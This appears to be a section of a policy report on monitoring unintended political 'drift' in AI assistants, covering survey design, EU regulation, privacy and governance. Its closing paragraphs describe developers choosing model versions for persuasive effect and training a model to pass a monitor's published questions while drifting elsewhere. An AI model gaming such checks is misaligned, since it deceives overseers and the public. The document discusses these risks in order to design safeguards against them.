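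Users influence other people, too. If an assistant moved its users by one point, and conversations with them moved everyone else by 0.3 points, comparing the two groups would show a difference of only 0.7 points. If half the population used the assistant, researchers would estimate an average shift of 0.35 points when the real one was 0.65. Randomizing individual users doesn't solve this, because people in the two groups can talk to each other. Randomizing whole towns or regions would reduce the problem, but there are far fewer regions than people, so the results would be less precise.

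Finally, non-users are becoming rarer. Metaxa and Engler cite a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans said they got news from AI at least occasionally. If only 10% of people eventually avoid it, researchers will need about 2.8 times as many respondents to compare users with non-users as precisely as they could with two equal groups. The remaining non-users may also be too unusual to serve as a good baseline. Researchers could then mostly compare users only with one another, as with Rose's Londoners. Surveys taken now will be hard to replace later, even if nobody yet knows which questions will matter.

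### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to come under these rules, according to Hajdari (2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* classes it as a very large online search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

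Under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses, including those to elections, fundamental rights and users' mental well-being. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that researchers approved under the Act will be able to request data to study these risks and judge OpenAI's response. They could presumably ask for A/B test results, or for how much weight users' ratings carry in training. Researchers without approval have a right only to publicly accessible data, which excludes private conversations.

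It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function, but that most ChatGPT use may not involve a web search. They think the rest could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. The duties might therefore cover an answer about a wealth tax if ChatGPT searched the web for it, but it's unclear whether they would if it didn't. Before the decision, *Between Search and Platform* (2026) pointed out that services like ChatGPT blur the line between the Act's categories. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the classification defensible but expects its effect to depend on how the Commission applies it.

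The EU's AI Act applies to more assistants. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation. The National Law Review reports that a 2026 law postponed other parts of the Act but not these rules.

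Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta, which has published the most detailed accounts of training on user feedback, isn't listed.

The code probably doesn't cover unintended drift. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes harmful manipulation as "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations" or important decision-makers, and drift is neither strategic nor targeted. However, the definition specifically includes influence that people can't reasonably detect, which does fit drift.

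Developers who sign the code must also look for other risks to society, such as risks to democratic processes. But to count as systemic, a risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A slight slant in an assistant matters because so many people use it, and a much weaker model could have the same slant. A regulator could reply that only a very capable assistant would attract so many users, though that would be a generous reading of the code.

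The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes some requirements that could help researchers. A developer must tell the AI Office how it trained a model, which might reveal the use of user feedback. It must also monitor the model after release and give enough outside evaluators free access to it. The evaluators would be entitled to test model versions with fewer safety measures, but not a version trained without user feedback. The code's suggestions for monitoring include collecting user feedback and supporting independent research, but it doesn't require anyone to survey what users believe. Collecting feedback could add to the problem if the developer also trains on it.

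### Privacy, misuse and who decides

Every method that uses real conversations puts private information at risk. Clio removes personal details and, as *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes, drops small groups of conversations and has a language model check the summaries for anything that could identify someone. *CLIOPATRA* examines how an attacker might still extract private information from such summaries. *Urania* (2025) points out that Clio's privacy protection is hard to guarantee because it depends on how well the language models work.

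*Urania* proposes a system with a formal guarantee called differential privacy, under which the published results would be almost the same whether or not any one conversation was included. This usually involves adding random noise. With a common privacy setting and one conversation per person, the noise would typically change a simple count, such as the number of answers that put revenue first in 10,000 conversations, by one or two. Measuring an aggregate shift is therefore easier to reconcile with privacy than explaining what happened to a particular user. But the guarantee covers only what the system publishes, and the developer would still hold the original conversations.

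Data on beliefs could also be used to persuade people. A company that surveyed its users after every release would learn which versions changed their opinions, and could start choosing versions for that effect. The measurements would then create the incentive to influence users that they were meant to detect. Forecasting carries the same risk, since a model that predicts persuasion can also be used to increase it, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

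An independent body could keep the survey data and tell the developer only whether each release passed. With four releases a year, the developer would get at most four bits of information a year, far too little to train a persuasive model. But withholding the data would make it harder for the developer to find the cause of a failure, and the independent body would hold sensitive data that a government might want.

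If a survey showed that an assistant had moved people one point towards the tax, the company might try to move them one point back, which would be deliberate influence. It would be safer to use surveys to decide which subjects need attention, and then correct the assistant's answers on those subjects, for instance by randomizing the order of arguments, without aiming for any particular level of public support.

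Someone must still decide which changes count as drift. Metaxa and Engler doubt that political neutrality always benefits the public, partly because they consider misinformation more common on the right, and they cite research in which training models for truthfulness made them lean left. Many conservatives would not accept a monitor built on those views. Dai and colleagues mention government standards such as the Trump administration's 2025 policy of buying only "ideologically neutral" models and China's requirement that generated content reflect "core socialist values". Either government could treat a departure from its preferred answers as drift.

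Separating measurement from judgement would reduce this problem. AI Watchman publishes its articles, its code and the models' responses, so critics can apply their own standards to the same data. The choice of topics still matters, but groups with opposing politics could each contribute questions. For factual claims, such as how much a tax would raise, they could compare answers with the best available evidence instead of a political midpoint.

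If a monitor published every question, a developer could train its model to do well on them while its other answers continued to drift. The monitor could instead keep some questions secret for a year or two, then release them with all the saved answers. Critics would have to wait to check those results, but a developer could not prepare for the questions.
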